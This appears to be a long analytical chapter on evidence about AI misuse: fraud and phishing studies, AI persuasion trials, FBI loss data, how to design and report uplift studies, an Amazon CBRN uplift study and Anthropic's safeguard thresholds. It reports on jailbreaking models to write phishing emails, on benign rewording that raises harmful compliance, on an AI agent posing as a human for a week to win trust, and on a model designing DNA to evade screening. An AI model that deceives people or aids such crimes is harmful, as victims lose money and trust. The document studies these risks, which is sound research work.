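A would-be fraudster might also want instructions. In February 2026, researchers at AISI published *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how much help models give to someone who asks for such instructions. With help from police and policy experts, the researchers chose three crimes: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote a question and a follow-up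 for each stage. The experts then checked that the scenarios were realistic.

Mai and colleagues wrote versions of their questions for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organized group. Each version came in two forms, one that admitted the criminal purpose and one that gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security. They wrote all the questions in advance, so the imaginary criminal could not try something else after a refusal.

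The 14 models came from five developers. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and two were downloadable models retrained to remove their safeguards. Mai and colleagues tested 20,088 combinations of question, model and settings, five times each. They compared GPT-4.1's grades with those of human experts, then used it to grade the answers on two six-point scales. One scale measured whether an answer was ready to use in a crime, and the other measured whether it gave more than a web search would. On both scales, a refusal scored 1 and generic information scored 2.

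Most answers were of little use to a criminal. On the first scale, 88.5 per cent scored 1 or 2, and 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. On the second scale, 67.5 per cent scored 1 or 2. Wording requests innocently raised the average score by 0.86 points on the first scale and 1.20 on the second. Simple attempts to override the safeguards through the model's standing instructions made no clear difference.

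The share of ready-to-use answers rose to 22.5 per cent for the two models without safeguards. One of them, a small version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had the highest predicted score for readiness to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest. The scores therefore depend at least as much on how readily a model helps as on how capable it is, and a well-guarded model with a low score could still be an effective assistant if its safeguards failed.

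Mai and colleagues conclude that information from the models gave relatively little uplift unless someone made a serious effort to get round the safeguards. They relied on experts to judge what people could find with a search engine, and did not measure it.

A compliant answer is also far from enough to defraud someone. The model without safeguards received a 4 for a reply about inventing a dating profile, even though the reply advised the user to be honest and not to create a false persona. Even with a perfect script, a fraudster would need someone to send it to and a way to collect the money. The test could also miss much of the help that fraudsters get. The compounds already have scripts and training courses, so they have little need for instructions. They use AI to translate and to write friendly messages, which a model has no obvious reason to refuse. AI could greatly increase fraud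 by saving labour, even if it never gave criminals any new information.

### AI-written phishing

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click on a link or hand over information. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a survey about AI-written messages with four levels of personal detail about the recipient's work. People found the most personalized messages more convincing than the least personalized ones and were more likely to say they would click. But wrong or vague details made them suspicious, so a fraudster with poor information may do worse by using it. Only the most personalized messages mentioned a colleague, so the colleague's name could explain some or all of the effect. The survey also relied on what people said they would do, and people who expect a trick may respond differently from people rushing through their email.

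For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link. The volunteers knew that they were in a study of email, which may have made them more careful. Heiding and Lermen call the 12 people "compromised", but the link led only to a page about the study, and nobody knows how many would have entered a password or sent money. The study included no emails written by people, so it cannot show whether AI made the emails more effective.

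The 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues did include that comparison. They divided 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, into four groups:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by a person | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the true rates for AI and the experts could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. A human expert could presumably have done better with time to research every target, but few criminals could do that for thousands of people. Using an economic model rather than observed profits, Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable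 when the audience is large.

Defenders can use the same systems. In the same work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could still be 10 per cent, and an office would soon switch off a filter that blocked one in ten legitimate emails.

### A week of conversation

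Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could also build trust over time. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that made it type at a human pace and remember earlier days. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

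The volunteers reported trusting the AI more than the human partner, and 46 per cent installed the AI's app, compared with 18 per cent for the human's. One described the AI as "a very good listener". They also sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of all their messages.

The percentages correspond to ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Since the same volunteers met both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. On a standard two-sided exact test, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may just have preferred the productivity tool.

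The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who did this as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. The volunteers also didn't have to risk any money. The trial is decent evidence that an AI system could pass as a person for a week and win people's trust, but much weaker evidence that AI does this better than a professional.

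The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular moderation tools, which flagged none of them. A message asking how someone's day went is harmless unless one knows why the sender is asking, so safeguards that check messages one at a time will probably keep missing this kind of fraud. A bank, however, can still notice a customer sending their savings to an unfamiliar account.

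### Raising money for charity

The best evidence that AI can talk people into giving away money comes from a donation study by researchers from AISI, Oxford and elsewhere. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each of the 2,888 participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus from the study.

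Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The AI was a little more than three times as effective, though this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but more of its advantage came from larger gifts. When people were given a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

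Asking for a donation differs from fraud in several ways. The participants had volunteered for a study, the charity was real, and the most they could lose was a £1 bonus. A fraudster has to reach people who have not agreed to talk, get them to risk their own savings, and hope that no relative or bank clerk intervenes. Lying may help a fraudster, since a promise of huge profits can be more tempting than a good cause, but the victim may discover the lie. The result shows that AI can be very good at getting someone who is already listening to part with money, which is one part of a fraud.

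Other experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a further limit. When AI argued about politics, it beat even champion debaters, apparently because it could produce many factual claims quickly. When the researchers limited it to short messages at a human pace, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A fraudster using AI to pose as a lonely widow has to accept the same limits, because a victim is unlikely to fall in love with someone who answers every text instantly and at length. An AI posing as a company's help desk would not have this problem. Fraudsters also benefit because people were poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

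### Why rising losses do not measure AI's effect

The losses people reported to the FBI rose by 26 per cent in 2025. It is tempting to credit AI with much of this, but the longer record makes that difficult:

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
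| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Fraud losses grew fastest before ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. AI may still have added to later losses, since growth might have slowed even more without it, but the totals cannot show whether it did.

The totals also depend on how many victims complain. AARP, an organization for older Americans, points out that much fraud goes unreported. If victims reported 12 per cent of their losses instead of 10, the official figure would rise by a fifth with no increase in fraud.

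We can learn a little from the average loss per complaint. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints rose by 37 per cent and losses by 59 per cent, so the average loss rose by about 16 per cent. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, complaints rose by 48 per cent and losses by only 25 per cent, so the average fell by about 16 per cent. We would expect the second pattern if AI let fraudsters contact many more people who had less to lose, but also if more people with small losses had started to complain.

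In 2025 the FBI began to publish figures for complaints related to AI. It counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of all reported losses. These figures could be too high or too low, because the FBI counts a complaint as related to AI if it mentions AI. They could include a victim who invested in a fake AI company, even if the fraudster never used a chatbot, and would leave out a victim who was deceived by a chatbot without knowing it.

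The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, mostly because a much larger share of them involved investment fraud, where losses are large. Among investment fraud complaints, the average was about $145,000 with the label and $118,500 overall. Among romance fraud complaints, it was about $30,000 with the label and $40,000 overall.

People reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud, of which $632 million was labeled as involving AI. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would look the same if most of these frauds had not involved AI. Records from inside a fraud operation would be better evidence. If police seized a scam compound's files, they could compare how many victims each worker handled, and how much those victims paid, before and after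 the compound adopted AI.

### Many small harms and one rare catastrophe

If AI added 1 per cent to reported fraud losses, it would cost victims about $177 million a year. A rare disaster can have the same expected cost, but fraud is much easier to manage because the losses come every year. A bank that delays large payments to new accounts can soon see whether its customers are losing less, and drop the delay if they are not. After ten years without a pandemic, nobody could tell whether the precautions against one had worked or had never been needed. A developer that underestimates how much its model helps fraudsters can correct the mistake after some people have lost money, but it might not discover a similar mistake about pandemics until one had begun.

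Each fraud is small only compared with such a disaster. In 2025, 12,444 people aged 60 or over each reported losing more than $100,000, which for many of them may have been most of their savings. The totals also leave out the people held captive in the compounds. If AI became cheaper than forced labour, fewer people might end up in the compounds even as the number of fraud victims rose, and an assessor who counted only money would miss this.

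Frequent small harms are also easy to overlook in a safety policy. If a policy applies only to single incidents that cause at least $1 billion of damage, no romance scam will meet the threshold, however many a model makes possible.

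## Designing an uplift study and stating its result

Police and banks collect new evidence about fraud every day. To find out whether AI helps people commit a rarer harm, researchers usually have to run an uplift study, which compares people working with and without AI. The work has six steps:

1. Name the threat actor and the condition to test.
2. Fix the baseline.
3. List the conditions that the researchers will supply and those they will leave out.
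4. Choose the outcome.
5. Decide how large an effect would matter.
6. State the result together with all of these choices.

Researchers should finish the first five before they collect any data, because once the data are in, it is easy to find reasons why any result is reassuring or alarming.

### Choosing the actor, the condition and the baseline

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help petty criminals break into the networks of small companies. The actor is a pair of people who have run online scams, can't program, and have $5,000 and a month to spare. They have a motive and know somebody who buys stolen data. The condition they lack is the ability to find and exploit a weakness in a network, so the study should test whether the model gives them that ability. The participants should also be people who can't program. Computer science students would be easier to recruit,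 but many of them already have the ability, so the study would measure the model's effect on a different kind of actor.

The control group should have whatever these criminals would use if the new model did not exist. If it has only a search engine, the study measures what AI adds to a search engine. But the criminals can already download a free model, so a developer deciding whether to release a new one needs a control group that has the free one. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, and one of them made the same point about programming assistants. Programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so any gain from Copilot is relative to the tools they would otherwise use. Readers need to know what the control group used to interpret a result such as "an uplift of 30 per cent".

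*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the AI system does the task alone. If the AI alone scores as high as people do with its help, those people may just be passing on its answers. If it scores higher alone, as models did on several of the tests Zhang and colleagues gave to novices, people are wasting some of its help. Researchers can't run this condition for laboratory bench work unless the AI controls a robot.

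### What a free laboratory leaves untested

Hong and colleagues supplied their novices with a laboratory and materials, because otherwise most of them would have spent eight weeks failing to buy equipment. The trial therefore tested skill and not the whole route. The chance of getting through both stages is

$$P(\text{laboratory and materials}) \times P(\text{success at the bench} \mid \text{laboratory and materials})$$

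and the trial provides evidence only about the second factor.

A study that gives novices a free laboratory can overstate or understate how much AI would help them with the whole process, which includes getting a laboratory and materials. In a hypothetical trial, 10 per cent of novices succeed without AI and 20 per cent succeed with it. If only one in 50 could get a laboratory and materials outside the trial, 0.2 per cent would succeed without AI and 0.4 per cent with it. AI still doubles the chance of success, but the gain falls from 10 percentage points to 0.2. AI might also help people get a laboratory, however. If one in 25 could get what they need with AI's help, 0.8 per cent would succeed, which is four times the share without AI, whereas the trial found only a doubling.

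People who could get access to a laboratory may also differ from the trial participants, because someone who can persuade a laboratory to let them in has probably had some training.

### Choosing an outcome and a threshold

Task completion is the most convincing outcome to measure, but it is informative only if the task is neither too easy nor too hard. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, since otherwise AI has little room to help. They judged their own task at Los Alamos too easy by this standard. The task in the trial by Hong and colleagues was too hard, so hardly anyone finished it with or without AI.

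Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest splitting the task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants could not try to produce the virus until they had succeeded in growing cells, so the two groups that reached the virus task were no longer random halves of the participants.

Researchers studying a dangerous task have to use a harmless substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a substitute only if people's performance on it predicts their performance on similar tasks, and they suggest that it should explain at least a quarter of the variation. That is a low threshold, and nobody can ethically test whether the substitute predicts performance on the dangerous task itself.

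The researchers then decide how large an effect would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, *U* is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the system has given people a new ability. The ratio is easy to understand, but readers also need the raw numbers, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent gives the same ratio as a rise from 10 to 50 per cent. In a small study, one lucky participant can make *U* infinite. Ratios of marks are worse, because they depend on where the scale starts. Marks of 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 give a ratio of 2, but if the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the marks would be 1 and 3 and the ratio would be 3.

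A study can also raise a false alarm or miss a real effect. Its *power* is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often accept 80 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95 per cent for the smallest effect that would worry a safety team, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is stricter about false alarms. It recommends that researchers require a p-value below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, before making a new claim about AI's effects. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference.) These recommendations conflict only if the same threshold has to apply to both the researchers' claims and the developer's actions. A developer can reasonably add safeguards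 based on evidence that the researchers still call suggestive.

### Amazon's study of attack plans

In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, one of the largest uplift studies so far. They tested whether an unreleased model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

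The researchers set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants. In biology, for example, participants had to have passed at least one relevant university course but could not have a degree in the field. The researchers reasoned that someone with no training could not act on the model's advice, while an expert would not need it. These limits exclude biology graduates with laboratory experience, who may gain more from AI than beginners do. More than 2,000 people registered, and the researchers ended up with 527 usable participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531.

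Each participant read a profile of an imaginary attacker and a scenario that fixed the weapon, the target and the budget. In three of the four domains, the attacker was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 had to acquire material and take it across a border. Participants then wrote a plan, stage by stage, in one of three groups:

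| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan using the internet | Revised the plan using the model |
| B | Wrote a plan using the internet | Did not take part |
| C | Wrote a plan using the model | Did not take part |

This design separates two kinds of help. *Generative uplift* is the model's effect on plans written from scratch, which the researchers measured by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. *Revisionist uplift* is its effect on existing plans, which they measured by comparing group A's second-day plans with its first-day plans. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so group A's plans might have improved just because people had four more hours to work on them.

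At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Staff had removed remarks that would have revealed this. The technical experts judged how accurate and complete each stage was and how likely it was to work. The security specialists judged whether the attacker would be caught. The paper reports 67 experts, but its lists add up to 78, probably because 11 people served on both the radiological and nuclear panels.

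Gupta and colleagues defined material uplift as a gain on at least one of these measures that was at least 10 per cent of the scale and statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 25 measures, for instance, a gain on any one of them would need a p-value below 0.002. The gain had to meet both requirements in both the generative and the revisionist comparisons.

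Only the radiological domain met this definition. The researchers also checked how often experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level, and how likely they thought the model-assisted plans were to succeed:

| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
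| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not applicable |

The model gave expert-level instruction in every domain at least some of the time, but in three domains this did not produce material uplift. A model can give good instruction without improving people's plans much beyond what they could write using the internet.

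The thresholds in the last two columns come mostly from records of past plots. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 led to the use of an agent, compared with 3 of 42 radiological plots. The threshold is therefore lowest where past plotters succeeded least often, so the 23 per cent that passed the radiological test would have failed the chemical one. These columns also have no control group, so they are not evidence of what the model added.

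The definition of material uplift makes false alarms unlikely, so the radiological result deserves to be taken seriously. But the definition could easily miss a real effect. A model that greatly improved plans written from scratch but did nothing for existing ones would not meet it, although an attacker needs only one good plan. In chemistry, for example, the model improved the operational side of revised plans, yet the result was negative. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that Bonferroni corrections can also hide real risks, and recommend publishing the uncorrected p-values as well. The three negative results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the positive result is of uplift.

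In another respect, the definition is too broad. A gain at one stage is enough to meet it, and the experts scored each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. A model could therefore provide "material uplift" at a stage that was never the bottleneck.

Amazon then trained the model to resist the requests that had produced uplift, updated its content filter and ran the test again. The changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds, so the radiological finding applies to a version that Amazon did not release.

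The Amazon study and the trial by Hong and colleagues tested different parts of a route:

| Condition | Hong and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Left out | Supplied on paper |
| Choice of method | Goals supplied; participants found their own procedures | Weapon and target supplied |
| Written knowledge | Tested as part of the work | Tested |
| Equipment and materials | Supplied | Planned for, but not acquired |
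| Practical skill | Tested | Left to the experts' estimates |
| Avoiding detection | Left out | Left to the experts' estimates |

Even if both studies had found large effects, their combined results could not have supported a finding about the whole route, because the studies used different people and tasks and neither required participants to acquire anything.

### How much the laboratory trial rules out

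In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the completion rates of 5.2 per cent with AI (4 of 77 people) and 6.6 per cent without it (5 of 76) give a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The usual formula for the uncertainty in such a difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

where $p_1$ and $n_1$ are the success rate and size of the AI group, and $p_0$ and $n_0$ are those of the control group. Here it gives 3.8 points. A rough 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 times this amount on each side of the estimate, from about −9 to +6 points.

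The formula is unreliable when so few people succeed. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small counts, gives an interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points. Hong and colleagues report the result as a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI may have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters, or it may have more than doubled it.

The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish, and chose a sample size that would give 90 per cent power to detect that difference. Because the tasks were harder than expected, the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance on the planned test, so twice as many successes as the control group would still not have been a significant difference.

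We can estimate how many people it would take to detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with 80 per cent power:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.066(0.934)+0.132(0.868)\,]}{(0.132-0.066)^2}\approx 320 \text{ per group}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Testing only for improvement, as Hong and colleagues did, would reduce the number to about 250. Keeping the original test but raising the power to 95 per cent, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, would increase it to about 525. Any of these designs would need at least three times as many people as the trial had, each spending about 150 hours in a laboratory.

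"No significant difference" therefore does not mean "no uplift". The trial is strong evidence against a fivefold improvement under its conditions, but weak evidence about a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that might be a safety concern. An improvement that large would have meant about 25 successes in the AI group, and there were four.

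An *equivalence test* formalizes this reasoning. Before the study, researchers set the largest effect they would consider harmless, and they claim safety only if the whole interval lies within that limit. If Hong and colleagues had set the limit at 10 percentage points, they could have concluded that AI did not raise the completion rate by a worrying amount. If they had set it at 3 points, the same data would have been inconclusive. Researchers have to set the limit before they see the interval because otherwise they could choose a limit that fits the result.

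Whether the result for growing cells counted as "significant" depended on which participants were included. Among all 153, the AI group did better with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7 per cent of the AI group and 62.5 per cent of the control group succeeded, and the p-value was 0.025. Hong and colleagues were right to make the first analysis their main one, because the second leaves out people who gave up, and AI might affect who gives up. Both analyses suggest a moderate benefit, but a reader who sees only "significant" or "not significant" would think they contradict each other.

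### Changing models, baselines and users

A statistically precise study can still mislead. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed described several ways AI makes this more likely than in other studies, such as drug trials.

The model may change during the study. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update and could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone with AI gets the update at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a mixture of models. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Developers could prevent the problem by keeping a fixed version available until a study ends.

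The baseline can also change, because AI is now part of many search engines and other everyday tools and is hard to keep from a control group. Members of that group can also cheat more easily than patients in a drug trial, who would have to obtain the experimental drug. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's computers, but four of its 76 members still admitted to using them occasionally. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

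A moving baseline also makes it hard to compare studies over time. Suppose successive models raise novices' success rate from 5 to 8 per cent, then to 12, then to 17. A developer that compares each model only with the one before never finds a gain of more than 5 points, although the rate has more than tripled. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Developers can avoid it by also comparing every new model with the same early reference point.

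Uplift also depends on participants' skill with AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, and perhaps much more for the same person six months later. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before dividing them into groups. Training both groups is good practice, because training only the AI group might also teach that group some biology. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it after years of practice, and a study of present users can't measure that directly.

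Paid volunteers are less motivated than someone determined to do harm. They may give up sooner, or they may work harder because somebody is watching. Researchers can offer a bonus for success, but a large bonus gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Finally, a study usually covers only one route to a harm, and AI may still help people along another.

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked for an AI company. Companies run many of the studies that affect release decisions, so the list may omit problems specific to those studies.

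### Describing how AI helps, or testing whether it does

Given these difficulties, Romero-Severson and colleagues take the more radical view that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical power and instead describe in detail how people use AI. They argue that participants differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for formal tests to make sense, and that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such a study. They would record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and give observers' notes the same weight as success rates.

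Detailed observation can reveal things that a success rate cannot. For example, the imaginary red button at Los Alamos showed that instructions for particular machines were a weak point. It also suggested that a developer could add a safeguard by training a model to refuse to explain how to operate certain laboratory equipment.

Differences between participants are a reason to assign them at random and recruit more of them. Without a fair comparison, observers can't tell whether people with AI made fewer mistakes than they would have made without it. Some decisions are yes or no. For example, Amazon used its thresholds to decide whether its model was ready for release.

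Romero-Severson and colleagues' rule of thumb for sample size is also doubtful. They suggest making the AI group about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1 per cent, the group would need at least 100 people, so that the study could catch a success that happens about once in 100 attempts. But how often people give up is different from how often they succeed. Even if the two rates were equal, a group of 100 would have only a 63 per cent chance of including at least one success, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 300 people.

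A large trial can include close observation. Hong and colleagues tracked participants through 22 steps and read their conversations with the models, so they could compare the groups fairly and see where AI helped. Such a trial is expensive, and no developer could repeat it for every new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large studies, then building cheap tests around the points where AI made a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues would use past studies to predict uplift from a model's benchmark scores, and run a new human study when the prediction crosses a threshold. Both ideas are sensible, but too few comparable studies exist so far to make such predictions reliable, and a new model might help people in ways the old tests don't measure.

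### Reporting enough to check the claim

Readers can allow for a study's limits only if they know what the researchers did. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that it is often unclear from developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers should say which threat a test is relevant to, which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and when they set those scores. They should also name the exact model version, list the active safeguards and describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean. If a detail might help an attacker, they can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. The standard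 covers only the quality of the report, so a developer can comply fully while describing a poor test.

The 28 criteria apply to benchmarks. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues provisionally advise reporting participants' experience and training with AI, the models and extra tools they could use, and whether safeguards were on.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers check whether they can state their final claim in one sentence that specifies the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison and the length of the study. For a study of misuse, the sentence should also include what the researchers supplied.

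The trial by Hong and colleagues could easily give rise to both of the following mistakes. Someone who wanted to raise the alarm might write:

> A randomized trial found that AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to build a dangerous virus.

The figure of 1.4 comes from an analysis that pooled five separate tasks after the trial, and the virus was harmless. A corrected version would be:

> An analysis done after the trial estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task in a laboratory that supplied equipment and materials, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

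Someone who wanted to reassure people might write:

> A randomized trial found that AI does not help novices do laboratory work.

This treats the lack of a significant difference as proof that there was none. It should say:

> For eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a laboratory that supplied equipment and materials. The share who finished three central tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with access to mid-2025 AI models than with the internet alone (95 per cent interval for the difference about −10 to +7). This result neither shows that AI access helped nor rules out that it doubled the share who finished.

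## Deciding while a condition is missing or unknown

A developer with a finished model can rarely wait for a trial large enough to settle a doubtful result. It has to decide what to do about a misuse route that is possible in theory after marking materials "blocked" and practical skill "unknown". It can restrict the model now, release it while building the restriction anyway and monitoring the missing condition, or wait for better evidence before doing either.

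When we know a condition is missing, we can watch for it to change. For example, if suppliers refuse to sell to a group today, we can watch for the day they stop refusing. But if we don't know whether the group has the skill, watching isn't enough, because the group may have had it all along and there would be no change to notice. We have to investigate or act on our best guess.

### What favours acting, preparing or waiting

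The worse and less reversible a harm would be, the smaller the chance of it that justifies acting. For example, even a small chance of an epidemic can justify a filter, because a developer can switch the filter off in a day if it proves needless, while nobody can undo an epidemic.

Preparation matters most when a safeguard takes longer to build than the missing condition takes to be met. If a filter needs six months of work and a supplier could drop its checks next month, a developer that hasn't started is already late. Fast progress in AI shortens the time available. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company's models went from scoring below expert virologists to scoring comfortably above them in one year on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

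The main reason to delay restrictions is that they would certainly take something away from legitimate users, while the harm they are meant to prevent may never happen. Waiting is most reasonable when the first harms would be small and visible, as with fraud, and the developer could respond quickly.

### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well short of this threshold, but the company still began building the protections for its next top model so that they would be ready and it could learn from running them.

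That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on the relevant tests. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model under ASL-3 in May 2025. The company said it might return to the older protections if further tests showed that the new ones were unnecessary.

The restriction was fairly narrow. Filters scanned requests and answers in real time and at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long series of exchanges, because a single textbook fact gives an attacker little help. Organizations it had vetted could get exemptions. The company expected some false alarms and a moderate increase in computing costs.

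Anthropic describes the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and concedes that its written trials leave out tacit knowledge, materials and persistence. It doubted that those barriers would hold, because DNA synthesis had become cheaper and laboratory kits more standard. In a 2024 pilot, eight people tried basic laboratory work. AI gave no visible benefit, but even those with only the internet did surprisingly well. A pilot with eight people doing simple tasks is weak evidence, and the later trial by Hong and colleagues, in which few novices finished harder tasks, suggests that practical skill is still an obstacle.

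OpenAI has also treated models as "High" in biology without proof of harm. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that OpenAI's definition as of May 2025 classes a model as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Like the "Critical" label for Astra in cybersecurity, this describes a capability, whereas proof of harm would require an attack or an experiment that nobody should run.

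The problem with this approach is that "we could not rule it out" describes what the developer knows. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. If he is right, a rule of adding safeguards unless tests rule out the danger will eventually apply to every capable model, whatever the real risk. Such a rule is easy to defend when it leads to a narrow filter with little downside, but much harder to defend as a reason to withhold a whole model.

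### The CB-1 and CB-2 findings of 2026

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, defines the two thresholds Anthropic now uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use *known* weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing *novel* ones. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is public and has stricter filters, while Mythos is for vetted users.

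Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it says nobody can be fully confident either way. One reason is that the model is more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had "conservatively" given the same status, so this precaution is partly based on an earlier one. The rest of the reasoning comes from tests. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. On another test, the model had to design DNA that would get past suppliers' screening and still work. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, while even the "low concern" level required all ten. These scores don't reduce the uncertainty about the actor's bench skill and materials.

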